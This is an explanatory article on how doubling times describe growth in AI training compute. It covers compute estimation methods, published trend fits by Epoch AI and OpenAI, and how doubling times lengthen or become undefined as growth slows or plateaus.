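# Doubling time as a measure of growth in AI training compute, and what happens to it when growth levels off

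## What does a doubling time say about AI training compute?

Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to become twice as large. Forecasters of artificial intelligence use it for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Training compute for the largest language models has doubled about every five months since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development. A doubling time is easy to remember and extrapolate, but it describes growth at a steady rate and becomes awkward to use once the rate changes.

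### Training compute and the FLOP

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, computers repeatedly run text through the model, compare its output with the real text, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Nearly all of this work consists of additions and multiplications. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of FLOP per second. Some writers use "FLOPs" for either, so a figure with that label may be a total or a speed.

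Chips often fuse one multiplication and one addition into a single instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts this as two FLOP, to match the way chip makers quote performance. Some papers report compute in petaflop/s-days instead of FLOP. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in a day, or about 10^20 FLOP.

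The totals are written in scientific notation, in which 3e23 means a 3 followed by 23 zeros. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took about 4.7e17 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's database. OpenAI's GPT-3 (May 2020) took about 3.1e23, its GPT-4 (March 2023) about 2.1e25, and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) about 5.0e26. Ostrovsky (2026) calculates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that if every person on Earth did one calculation per second, they would need about 400 million years to complete a training run of 1e26 FLOP. At the same rate, Grok 4's training run would take about two billion years.

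Many of these numbers are estimates because developers often do not publish the real ones. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page grades each by confidence and puts GPT-4 in the lowest grade, "speculative", where the 90 percent interval runs from about a thirtieth of the stated value to about thirty times it. The Grok 4 figure relies on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. Grok 4 is the largest known run on Epoch AI's list, but there has probably been a larger one since. A rough calculation on the forum LessWrong, under the post *My picture of the present in AI*, puts Anthropic's Mythos at about 1e27 FLOP.

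By convention, training compute figures cover only the final version of a model and leave out experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research and development compute spending at each of three developers, OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The doubling time for final runs may therefore differ from the doubling time for all of a company's computing.

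Forecasters follow training compute largely because they can measure it. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) name compute, data and algorithms as the three factors behind progress in machine learning. They study compute because it is the easiest of the three to quantify, and treat it as a proxy for progress in the field. Support for this proxy comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in 2024 that greater scale accounted for about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models, and called compute the best available predictor of broad capabilities.

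Lawmakers also use training compute to classify models. Under *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. GPT-3 is well below that threshold, while the central estimate for GPT-4 is about twice the threshold and the estimate for Grok 4 is fifty times the threshold. How many future models will cross a fixed threshold like this depends heavily on how fast compute grows.

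### From a growth rate to a doubling time

Suppose that training compute starts at C₀ and grows at a constant continuous growth rate g. After t years it is

C(t) = C₀ · e^(gt)

The doubling time T is the wait after which compute has doubled, so C(t + T) = 2 · C(t). Writing both sides out gives C₀ · e^(g(t+T)) = 2 · C₀ · e^(gt). The starting value and the date both cancel, which leaves e^(gT) = 2. Taking the natural logarithm of each side then gives

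T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

Since t has dropped out, it makes no difference whether one starts the clock in 2020 or in 2025. Every doubling takes equally long.

A rough estimate of g needs only two measurements. It is the logarithm of the later one minus the logarithm of the earlier one, divided by the years between them. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute rose about 1,600-fold in 5.1 years. The logarithm of 1,600 is about 7.4, so g is about 1.45 per year and T is about 0.48 years, or just under six months. This is somewhat longer than Epoch AI's 5.2 months, which comes from a trend through many models rather than two hand-picked ones.

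Taking the logarithm of the growth equation gives ln C(t) = ln C₀ + g · t, which is linear in t with slope g. Steady exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step up multiplies compute by ten. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

Only exponential growth has a single doubling time. For a curve of any shape, we can measure the slope of ln C at a given date, g(t), and compute T(t) = ln 2 / g(t). This is how long the next doubling would take if growth continued at that date's rate. T(t) is constant only if g(t) is constant, which makes the curve a straight line on a logarithmic chart and therefore an exponential.

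Under linear growth, unlike exponential growth, the doubling time keeps getting longer. Suppose a developer's largest training run uses 1e26 FLOP, and that figure rises by 1e26 every year. The first doubling, to 2e26, takes one year. The next, to 4e26, takes two, and the one after that takes four. A single doubling time for the whole series would be an average that depends on the chosen start and end dates.

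### Converting between units

Forecasters write the same growth rate in several ways. If compute grows by a factor f each year, the continuous growth rate is ln f and the doubling time in months is 12 · ln 2 / ln f. Compute grows by log₁₀ f orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, per year.

| Factor per year | Continuous growth rate (g) | Doubling time | OOM per year | Percent growth per year | Total growth in five years |
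|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 1.61 | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 400% | 3,125x |
| 2.5x | 0.92 | 9 months | 0.40 | 150% | 98x |
| 1.4x | 0.34 | 2.1 years | 0.15 | 40% | 5.4x |
| 1x | 0 | none | 0 | 0% | 1x |

The top row is the current trend for frontier language models, which are those among the largest by training compute when they come out. The second row matches the growth that Epoch AI finds since 2024 in the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. At 1.4x per year, training compute would grow about as fast as the speed of the chips in large training runs has grown. The bottom row is a plateau, where g is zero. Compute never doubles, and the doubling time is undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

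Conversions between these measures are easy to get wrong. Growth of 5x per year is growth of 400 percent, because the first 100 percent is the starting amount. A continuous rate of 1.61 per year also means 5x growth, not growth of 161 percent, because it compounds at every instant and multiplies the quantity by e^1.61, or about 5, over a year. The banker's shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage growth estimates doubling time well at low rates, such as those on savings accounts, but for 400 percent growth it gives about two months when the correct figure is about five.

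Rounding the slope can also make the doubling time calculated from it inaccurate. Sevilla and colleagues list a slope of 0.2 OOM per year for the decades before 2010 and a doubling time of 21.3 months, but a slope of exactly 0.2 would give 18 months. Both entries are right, because the slope is rounded to one decimal place. When growth is slow, a small difference in the slope makes a large difference in the doubling time.

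### Two ways to take compute apart

Training compute is a product of other quantities, and one can split it up in more than one way. The first identity is financial:

training compute = spending × computation per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million. Dividing the model's training compute, 5.0e26 FLOP, by that cost gives roughly 1e18 FLOP per dollar.

Training compute is the amount spent multiplied by the compute each dollar buys, so the yearly growth factors of the two multiply and their continuous growth rates add. Epoch AI reports that training costs have risen 3.5x per year and that the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen 1.49x per year. The product is 5.2x, close to the 5x trend in compute, although the comparison is rough because the price figures start in 2023 and the compute trend in 2020. On these figures, about three-quarters of the continuous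 growth rate comes from bigger budgets. If budgets froze and chips kept improving at the same pace, compute would double every 1.7 years.

The second identity is physical:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Epoch AI says it is typically 30 to 50 percent for large runs, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. As an example, Epoch AI estimates the training compute of ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which is the number of chips multiplied by the number of days they ran. A V100 has a peak speed of 1.25e14 FLOP/s, a day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 0.3. Multiplying these four numbers gives 8.1e21 FLOP.

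The LessWrong estimate for Mythos has the same form, with 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (or an equivalent number of Amazon's) at 2e15 FLOP/s each, running for three months at 40 percent utilisation, for a total of 1.3e27 FLOP. Every input is a guess about a private company, so the result is accurate to perhaps the nearest power of ten.

This identity also splits growth into parts. Epoch AI looked at models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest at release, and found that the number of chips grew 1.69x per year, the duration of training 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. Utilisation may have added another 1.1x, but only 22 models had data on it. The first three multiply to about 3.6x, somewhat less than the 4.2x the same analysis measured directly for compute, because different models are missing different data.

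The parts matter because some have less room to grow than others. If training runs started at 90 days and their length grew by 1.53x every year, they would last more than two years by the end of the fifth year. Total compute can follow a straight line even when one component is close to its limit.

### A past rate and a forecast

A doubling time is measured from models that developers have already trained, so using it as a forecast means assuming that g will stay the same. Epoch AI made this assumption explicit in 2024, when it recommended 4x to 5x per year as a baseline for future growth, to be adjusted for bottlenecks or speed-ups. The DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman goes further in *The Exponential Compute Ramp*. He argues that AI progress will continue if compute keeps growing, and he predicts that it will keep growing.

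OpenAI's 2018 post *AI and Compute*, an early use of the measure, found a doubling time of 3.4 months. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon, but it also warned that past trends cannot show how long growth will last.

Projections of training compute depend heavily on that assumption. Starting from Grok 4 in mid-2025, growth of 5x per year leads to a training run of about 1.6e30 FLOP in mid-2030, while 2.5x leads to about 5e28 and 1.4x to 2.7e27. The highest of these is nearly 600 times the lowest, and all of them are consistent with the same history up to 2025. Choosing between them requires a reason to expect one value of g over another, and if g is going to change, a doubling time may not be a good way to express it.

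## How are doubling times for training compute estimated?

Nearly all published doubling times for training compute come from the same procedure. Researchers estimate the compute used to train each model in a set, decide which models to count, fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date, and convert the slope into a doubling time. The results still range from about three months to more than two years, mostly because researchers choose different models and dates.

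### Estimating each model's compute

The ImageGPT estimate above came from the hardware method, which multiplies chip-days by speed and utilisation. The main alternative is to count operations from the model's design. For each token, or piece of text, a language model needs about two FLOP per parameter to make its prediction (one multiplication and one addition). Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives

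training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data

Epoch AI prefers this method where developers have published enough detail, because it does not require a guess at utilisation.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) applies both methods to AlexNet. One image takes 1.5 billion FLOP to classify and three times that to train on, and training went through 1.2 million images 90 times, for a total of just under 5e17 FLOP. The hardware method gives almost the same number, based on two graphics chips running for five and a half days at a third of their peak speed. The two methods usually agree less closely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) reports a difference of about 1.4x across 23 models.

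When a developer publishes neither a model's design nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the training compute from the model's test scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models with known compute, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute the undisclosed model's scores would normally require. This overestimates the compute if the developer's algorithms are unusually efficient.

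Errors in individual estimates often have little effect on the doubling time, which depends on the slope of the fitted line. If every estimate were double the true value, the line would move up but its slope would stay the same. Random errors mostly add scatter. Errors that change over time are more damaging because they alter the slope. If estimates for 2020 were correct and those for 2025 were all double the true value, the trend would contain one false doubling on top of about eleven real ones.

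Researchers also have to decide which operations count as training. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind released in 2017, learned by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, who would count both operations, generating each move took about 5.4e13 FLOP and training the network on that move took about 1e11. OpenAI's chart puts AlphaGo Zero at more than 300,000 times AlexNet, which implies at least 1.4e23 FLOP, but Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5e20, probably because the newer figure leaves out self-play. AlphaGo Zero used far more training compute than anything else in 2017 by the higher figure, but by the lower one it ranks fifth among the notable models on Epoch AI's list up to that date. Several of the doubling times below depend on the higher figure.

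### Choosing the models and fitting the line

Models released at about the same time can differ enormously in training compute. GPT-4 took about 35,000 times as much as DiT-XL/2, an image generator that researchers at New York University published less than two weeks earlier. A trend through all models therefore describes something different from a trend through only those that used the most compute.

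One approach is to count "notable" models. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* counts a model as notable if it has more than 5,000 citations (1,000 in Epoch AI's 2024 trend study), more than a million monthly users, a state-of-the-art result or comparable historical importance. A model also qualifies if it cost more than $1 million to train, or more than 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. The most expensive is Grok 4, at about $490 million, so the threshold is now about $4.9 million. Hardly any model from the early 2010s could have qualified on cost, so this criterion adds mainly recent models and may make the trend line steeper.

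The other common approach is a running top N, which includes each model that was among the N largest released up to that date. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models as the running top 10. This rule avoids judging which models are important, but it depends on knowing about the largest training runs. If companies increasingly keep those secret, the fitted trend will be too slow.

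Once the models are chosen, the rest is ordinary regression. For model i, released at time tᵢ, the fitted equation is

ln Cᵢ = a + g · tᵢ + error

Least squares finds the values of a and g that minimize the sum of the squared errors. The doubling time is then ln 2 divided by g.

Researchers estimate the uncertainty in the slope with a method called the bootstrap. Sevilla and colleagues drew a random sample from their list of models, allowing repeats, and multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between one half and two to represent measurement error. They fitted a line to the result, repeated this 1,000 times, and reported the range that held the middle 95 percent of the slopes. Such a range shows how much the slope depends on which models are in the dataset. It does not account for the possibility that the rule for selecting models is a poor one, or that a straight line is the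 wrong shape.

### OpenAI's 3.4 months

OpenAI fitted its 2018 trend to 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero in late 2017. It picked results that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough detail for an estimate. It aimed to get each one right to within a factor of two or three. The slope gave a doubling time of 3.4 months, or about 11.5x per year, which OpenAI rounded to a factor of ten. (The first version of the post gave 3.5 months in the text and 3.43 for the fitted line, according to a copy of the passage kept by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI.)

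Comparing just two models, AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, gives nearly the same result. Training compute grew 300,000x, or about 18 doublings, in the 61 months between them, so each doubling took about 3.3 months. With so few systems, the end of the trend line depends heavily on the last few.

OpenAI later added older systems, starting with the perceptron of 1959, and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. It considered its estimates for these systems accurate only to the nearest order of magnitude.

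### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems released between 1952 and 2022. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. The change coincided with the rise of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Starting the second period in 2012 instead of 2010 made almost no difference. They also separated a group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled only about every ten months.

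This was slower than OpenAI's 3.4 months, so they refitted their data over OpenAI's period. Their 31 models from those years gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, which means OpenAI's small sample does not explain the gap. They got 4.5 months for December 2017 to February 2022, and 5.7 months for the two periods together.

Growth over the whole period was slower than in either part because the two trend lines do not meet. The first ends at about 1e21 FLOP and the second starts at about 5e19, twenty times lower, so a single line through all the data has to be flatter than both. AlphaGo Zero and a few other huge systems probably pulled up the end of the first line.

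Sevilla and colleagues considered two explanations for this. Either a single trend slowed after 2017, or a few companies with much larger budgets started a separate trend while ordinary models continued as before. They preferred the second explanation because, with the largest models removed, the doubling time was 4.5 months before December 2017 and 4.2 months after it, so growth in the remaining models did not slow. They also cited a 2021 analysis by Lyzhov, who found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020 because GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If there was only one trend, this result would mean that it broke down soon after OpenAI described it.

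This argument is weakest in how Sevilla and colleagues chose the large group. They picked out the large models by eye, then set a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice, at 0.76 standard deviations above the average logarithm of compute for models from around the same time. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 moved 12 more models into the large group but only lengthened its doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The doubling time therefore depends little on the exact cut-off, but treating these models as a separate group at all is still a judgement, and one the researchers said they were not confident in.

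### How choices change the answer

By May 2024, Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010, more than three times as many as in 2022. It also replaced the large-scale category with the running top 10. The table shows its growth estimates for different selections of models over periods ending in May 2024, with doubling times calculated from the central growth rates.

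| Models counted | Start | Factor per year (90% interval) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 | 4.1x (3.7 to 4.6) | 5.9 months |
| Running top 10 | 2010 | 5.3x (4.9 to 5.7) | 5.0 months |
| Large-scale models, 2022 definition | 2010 | 3.7x (3.4 to 4.0) | 6.4 months |
| Running top 10 without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2018 | 4.2x (3.6 to 4.9) | 5.8 months |
| Running top 10 with AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2018 | 3.3x (2.8 to 4.1) | 7.0 months |
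| Notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5x (7.4 to 12.2) | 3.7 months |
| Running top 10 language models | mid-2020 | 5.0x (3.1 to 7.3) | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's top models | August 2017 | 5.3x (2.5 to 10.2) | 5.0 months |
| OpenAI's flagship GPT models | GPT-1 (2018) | 10.9x (4.0 to 62.6) | 3.5 months |

The growth estimate depends on how the frontier is defined. Using the same database and years, the running top 10 gives 5.3x and the 2022 definition gives 3.7x, and their intervals do not overlap. The number of models in the running top matters much less. Epoch AI tried every value from 5 to 20 and got estimates between 5.15x and 5.44x.

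AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both DeepMind Go programs from 2017, have a large effect on the estimated growth rate because of where they fall in the period. In a dataset that ends in 2017, a very large value for AlphaGo Zero raises the end of the trend line and makes growth look faster. In a fit that concentrates on the years after 2018, the two systems raise the starting point, which lowers the growth rate from 4.2x to 3.3x. Epoch AI prefers to leave them out because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate data. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe language models, but it removes two of the largest training runs of their time from a trend meant to track the largest runs.

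The flagship GPT figure comes from only five models. According to Epoch AI's list, compute rose about 100-fold in the eight months between GPT-1 and GPT-2, but only about 70-fold in the nearly three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4. A single line fitted to all five models averages over this slowdown. Dropping or repeating one model in the bootstrap can change the line's slope greatly, which is why the interval runs from 4.0x to 62.6x. The estimate for OpenAI's top models as a whole is 5.3x, close to that for the rest of the field.

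Estimates from short periods are also uncertain. For notable models released after February 2022, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4x per year, but with an interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. With more data, a later fit to 428 notable models over the longer period gives 4.7x per year, with a narrower interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. Epoch AI's headline for the same chart, however, is 4.4x.

### Testing whether one line is enough

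All of these rates assume that a straight line on a logarithmic chart describes the period. Epoch AI tested that assumption in 2024 by comparing four curves:

- A simple exponential has one slope throughout.
- A kinked exponential changes slope at some date, but the two lines meet there.
- A discontinuous exponential can change slope and also jump up or down.
- A hyperbolic curve has a growth rate that keeps rising, so it bends upwards even on a logarithmic chart.

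A more flexible curve will always fit past data at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so a close fit alone does not settle the matter. Epoch AI's main test was the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k · ln n − 2 · ln L

Here n is the number of models, k is the number of adjustable quantities in the curve, and L is the likelihood, which is higher when the curve fits better. Lower scores are better. With 333 models, each additional adjustable quantity adds about 5.8 to the score, so it is worth including only if the better fit lowers the score by more than that.

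The second test was cross-validation. Epoch AI divided the models into ten groups, fitted each curve to nine of them, and measured the curve's squared error on the tenth. Epoch AI repeated this with each group left out in turn and averaged the errors. The table gives the results of both tests, with BIC shown as the difference from the simple exponential's. The frontier columns leave out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

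| Curve | Notable: BIC difference | Notable: prediction error | Frontier: BIC difference | Frontier: prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0 | 3.27 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Kinked | +6.2 | 3.27 | −20.9 | 0.51 |
| Discontinuous | +9.5 | 3.28 | −19.2 | 0.54 |
| Hyperbolic | +2.7 | 3.24 | +39.1 | 0.76 |

For notable models, the simple exponential has the best BIC, but the result is not decisive. The prediction errors are almost identical, and when Epoch AI repeated the comparison on bootstrap samples, the kinked curve beat the simple one in 42 percent of them, with the date of the kink ranging from 2013 to 2023. A single doubling time is an adequate summary here, mainly because the models are so scattered that a more complicated pattern would be hard to detect.

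Frontier models lie closer to their trend, and the kinked curve fits them clearly better than the simple exponential. Its BIC is better by about 21, and a difference of more than 10 conventionally counts as very strong evidence. It also came out ahead in every bootstrap sample. Its prediction error is only slightly lower, however, so the kink is more a description of past growth than the BIC difference alone might suggest. The hyperbolic curve does much worse on both tests, which is evidence against steadily accelerating growth at the frontier.

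The best estimate for the date of the kink, where growth slowed, is around 2018, with an 80 percent interval from October 2016 to August 2019. After the kink, training compute grew 4.2x per year, the rate in the earlier table, which means it doubled every 5.8 months. A single line fitted to frontier models from 2010 to June 2020 gives 6.9x per year, or a doubling every 4.3 months. The overall rate of 5.3x per year averages the faster early growth and the slower later growth.

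Including the two AlphaGo systems strengthens the case for a break but makes the later growth rate less certain. The 3.3x figure comes from the kinked curve, whose two halves must meet. On the same data, the discontinuous curve, which can jump in 2018, has a better BIC by about six points and puts recent growth at 4.35x. It therefore implies a much smaller slowdown than the kinked curve does.

Epoch AI suggests that before 2018, developers ran experiments that were small for the hardware available. Once they saw that larger models worked better, they could expand quickly by adding chips. OpenAI's account fits this: most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight chips, and large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP, developers needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but if it is right, the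 fast early growth was partly a one-off.

### The current estimate

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 5x per year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x, which corresponds to doubling times between 6.0 and 4.6 months. The estimate covers only language models and uses the running top 5 rather than the top 10.

The estimated growth rate depends on the starting date. Language models began with far less training compute than the largest systems in other fields and caught up around the release of GPT-3. In Epoch AI's 2024 study, a single line fitted to the top 10 language models since June 2017 gave growth of about 10x per year, while growth after mid-2020 was 5.0x per year. Starting in 2020 leaves out most of the catching up, so it better reflects growth at the frontier.

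Epoch AI last updated its dashboard in November 2026, but the largest known run it lists, Grok 4, dates from July 2025. The dashboard also puts total growth since 2020 at about 10,000-fold, which would take only 5.7 years at 5x per year. The estimate therefore provides little information about how fast the largest training runs have grown since late 2025.

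## What happens to a doubling time when growth slows or stops?

A doubling time lengthens unevenly as growth slows. A small slowdown barely changes it when compute is growing 5x per year, but a slowdown of the same size can add years or decades when growth is already slow. Once growth stops, there is no doubling time.

### Growth rates near zero

The doubling time is T = ln 2 / g, so a small change in the growth rate, written Δg, changes it by about

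ΔT ≈ −(ln 2 / g²) · Δg

The doubling time is T = ln 2 / g, where g is the continuous annual growth rate. Its sensitivity to changes in g is proportional to 1/g², so halving g makes T four times as sensitive to further changes. T lengthens by about a week and a half if g falls from 1.6 to 1.5, but from 3.5 years to 6.9 if g falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

The growth rate of world population fell from 0.98 percent in 2020 to 0.83 percent in 2021, according to *Population Growth for World*, a World Bank series on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. That change lengthened the doubling time from 71 years to 83. The same reduction of 0.15 percentage points in the current growth rate of training compute would lengthen its doubling time by less than four hours.

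| Factor per year | Continuous growth rate (g) | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 1.61 | doubles in 5.2 months |
| 2x | 0.69 | doubles in 1 year |
| 1.1x | 0.095 | doubles in 7.3 years |
| 1.01x | 0.010 | doubles in 70 years |
| 1x | 0 | neither |
| 0.99x | −0.010 | halves in 69 years |
| 0.9x | −0.105 | halves in 6.6 years |
| 0.5x | −0.69 | halves in 1 year |

When compute is shrinking, the formula gives a negative T. A doubling time of minus 6.6 years means that compute was twice its present size 6.6 years ago and, at the same rate of decline, will be half its present size 6.6 years from now. The halving time is ln 2 divided by the absolute value of g.

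Growing by 1 percent a year is almost the same as shrinking by 1 percent a year. After five years, compute would be about 5 percent higher or 5 percent lower. But the doubling times are 70 years and minus 69 years, where the negative figure means that compute halves every 69 years. As slight growth turns into slight decline, the doubling time gets longer and longer, becomes undefined when growth reaches zero, and then gives way to a very long halving time.

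### Instantaneous, fitted and realised doubling times

Under steady growth, it does not matter how one measures the doubling time. When the growth rate changes, the phrase can refer to three different quantities:

- The instantaneous doubling time, ln 2 / g(t), uses the growth rate at a single date.
- The fitted average comes from a trend line through a whole period's data, as most published figures for training compute do.
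- The realised doubling time is how long the quantity actually takes to double. One can measure it backwards, from the date when the quantity was half its present size, or forwards, to the date when it reaches twice that size.

The forward doubling time is the time R it takes for compute to double from its level at time t, so that ln C(t + R) − ln C(t) = ln 2. If growth keeps slowing, R is longer than the instantaneous doubling time, because the growth rate continues to fall before compute has doubled. The most recent doubling took less time than the instantaneous doubling time, because growth was faster then.

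When growth slows, the doubling time implied by the current growth rate can differ from how long the last doubling took and how long the next will take. World population grew 0.96 percent in 2024, which gives an instantaneous doubling time of 72 years. The latest doubling took only about 50 years, since the population was half as large in the mid-1970s. The next doubling will probably never happen. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* projects a rise from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

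The phrase "at the current rate" is ambiguous too. Laird (1965), in *Dynamics of Tumour Growth*, fitted curves to 19 sets of measurements from tumours in mice, rats and rabbits. The tumours' growth slowed as they got larger, so she compared them at the same stage, when each had reached 13.7 percent of its eventual size limit. She reported an "instantaneous" doubling time for each and warned that this time would lengthen as the tumour doubled.

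Laird calculated these times by dividing the number of cells present by the number added per day. For bone tumours in mice, 367 million cells divided by 16.6 million per day gives 22 days. This assumes that the tumour keeps adding the same number of cells each day. If it kept growing by the same percentage, as the formula ln 2 / g assumes, it would double in about 15 days. On Laird's fitted curve, doubling takes about 19 days. This is between the two estimates because the daily percentage growth was falling at that stage, but the daily number of new cells was still rising.

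### Equal yearly additions

Suppose that compute grows by a fixed amount b every year:

C(t) = C₀ + b · t

The growth rate is then g(t) = b / C(t), which falls as compute rises, and the instantaneous doubling time is

T(t) = ln 2 · C(t) / b

Each year adds b to C(t), so the instantaneous doubling time T lengthens by ln 2 years (8.3 months) every year. The next doubling requires adding another C(t), which takes C(t) / b years. That is always 44 percent longer than T and twice as long as the previous doubling took.

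In the earlier example, the largest training run starts at 1e26 FLOP and grows by 1e26 per year. After seven years it has reached 8e26, and one could report any of these figures:

| Measure after seven years | Value |
|---|---|
| Fitted average over the seven years | 2.5 years |
| Time the latest doubling took | 4 years |
| Instantaneous doubling time | 5.5 years |
| Time the next doubling will take | 8 years |

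A forecaster who used the fitted average to predict the next doubling would expect it in less than a third of the time it will take, even though the developer has added the same amount of compute every year.

World population has grown roughly linearly. Boucher (2018), in *The World's Population Hasn't Grown Exponentially for at Least Half a Century*, fitted a straight line to the United Nations' figures for 1961 to 2016. The line had an R² of 0.9992, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A perfect exponential with the same 2.4-fold rise would also score about 0.99 against a straight line, so the fit alone is not decisive. Boucher's other test, which is more convincing, showed that the percentage growth rate fell from over 2 percent in the early 1960s to under 1.2 percent, whereas exponential growth would have kept it constant. The method can also detect exponential growth, as it did for sub-Saharan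 Africa.

### Growth towards a ceiling

A logistic curve starts out like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling, K. Its growth rate shrinks as the remaining room shrinks:

g(t) = r · (1 − C(t) / K)

Here r is the initial growth rate, when C is tiny compared with K. If compute initially grows 5x per year, r is about 1.61. The curve's equation also gives the realised doubling time. Starting from a share x of the ceiling, compute takes (1/r) · ln[2(1 − x) / (1 − 2x)] years to double, as long as x is below one half.

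| Share of the ceiling | Instantaneous doubling time | Latest doubling took | Next doubling will take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 months | 5.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 10% | 5.7 months | 5.6 months | 6.0 months |
| 25% | 6.9 months | 6.3 months | 8.2 months |
| 40% | 8.6 months | 7.3 months | 13.4 months |
| 50% | 10.3 months | 8.2 months | never |
| 90% | 52 months | 17.9 months | never |

Once compute reaches half the ceiling, K, it never doubles again, because doubling from there would take it to K, which the curve approaches but does not reach. The instantaneous doubling time at that point is 10.3 months, which in other circumstances would indicate rapid growth. In absolute terms, compute is growing faster then than at any other time, since a logistic curve is steepest halfway up.

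Past data would give little warning of the slowdown. In the three years before the halfway point, compute rises 63-fold. That is nearly six doublings, an average of one every six months. A forecaster with only that average would expect another doubling within half a year.

Anything that grows toward a ceiling has no full doubling left once it reaches half that ceiling, whatever the exact shape of its curve. The curves that Laird fitted to tumours are steepest at about 37 percent of their ceiling instead of 50 percent, but the same is true of them.

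The doubling time T can lengthen even when compute has no ceiling. With equal yearly additions, T grows without limit, but so does compute, so it will always double again. On a logistic curve, the number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of K / C, which is about 3.3 at a tenth of the ceiling. T also lengthens at different rates in the two cases. Equal additions lengthen it by 8.3 months per year, while on the logistic curve above it goes from 52 months at 90 percent of the ceiling to about 20 years one year later. Early in a slowdown the curves look similar, so it is difficult to estimate a ceiling from early data.

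### Uncertainty intervals

Estimates of growth rates have error margins, and converting the rates into doubling times distorts those margins. For example, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for notable models grew 4.4x per year (1.5x to 11.8x) from February 2022 to May 2024. This is a doubling time of 5.6 months, with a 90 percent interval from 3.4 to 20.5 months.

The continuous growth rate behind these figures is 1.48, with an interval from 0.41 to 2.47 that is about symmetric around the central estimate. The doubling time's interval extends only 2.2 months below its central value but 15 months above it. This asymmetry comes entirely from dividing by the growth rate, g, and does not mean that the researchers thought slow growth more likely than fast growth.

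Fast growth has the opposite problem, because doubling times make very different rates look alike. When Epoch AI fitted notable language models with a trend that could change slope once, the interval for the later growth rate ran from 1.49x to 11,223x per year. The absurd upper figure probably comes from resampled datasets in which the slope changed so late that only a few months of data remained. The same interval expressed as doubling times runs from 27 days to 21 months, which looks far less strange.

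If the interval for a growth rate includes zero, converting each end separately to a doubling time gives a wrong answer. Suppose an analyst estimates that compute is growing 0.1 OOM per year, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.3. The doubling time in years is log₁₀ 2 (0.301) divided by the growth in OOM per year. The upper end gives a doubling time of about one year and the lower end gives about minus three years, so the analyst might report an interval from minus three years to one year.

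Converting the limits of a growth estimate of −0.1 to 0.3 OOM per year into doubling times gives an interval from −3 years to 1 year, which includes values the data make unlikely and leaves out the likely ones. For example, it includes a doubling time of six months, which would require growth of 0.6 OOM per year, twice the upper limit, but excludes the central estimate of a doubling every three years. The correct range is a doubling time of one year or more, or a halving time of three years or more. Zero growth falls between these two ranges and has no doubling time. The original interval in OOM per year contains the same information and is much easier to read.

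### Averaging doubling times

Forecasters often want to summarize several scenarios in a single number. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to training compute growing 5x per year, as it has since 2020, and 1.4x per year. The doubling times are 5.2 and 24.7 months, and their mean is 15 months. But the growth rates are 0.70 and 0.15 orders of magnitude per year, and their mean is 0.42, which corresponds to a doubling time of 8.5 months.

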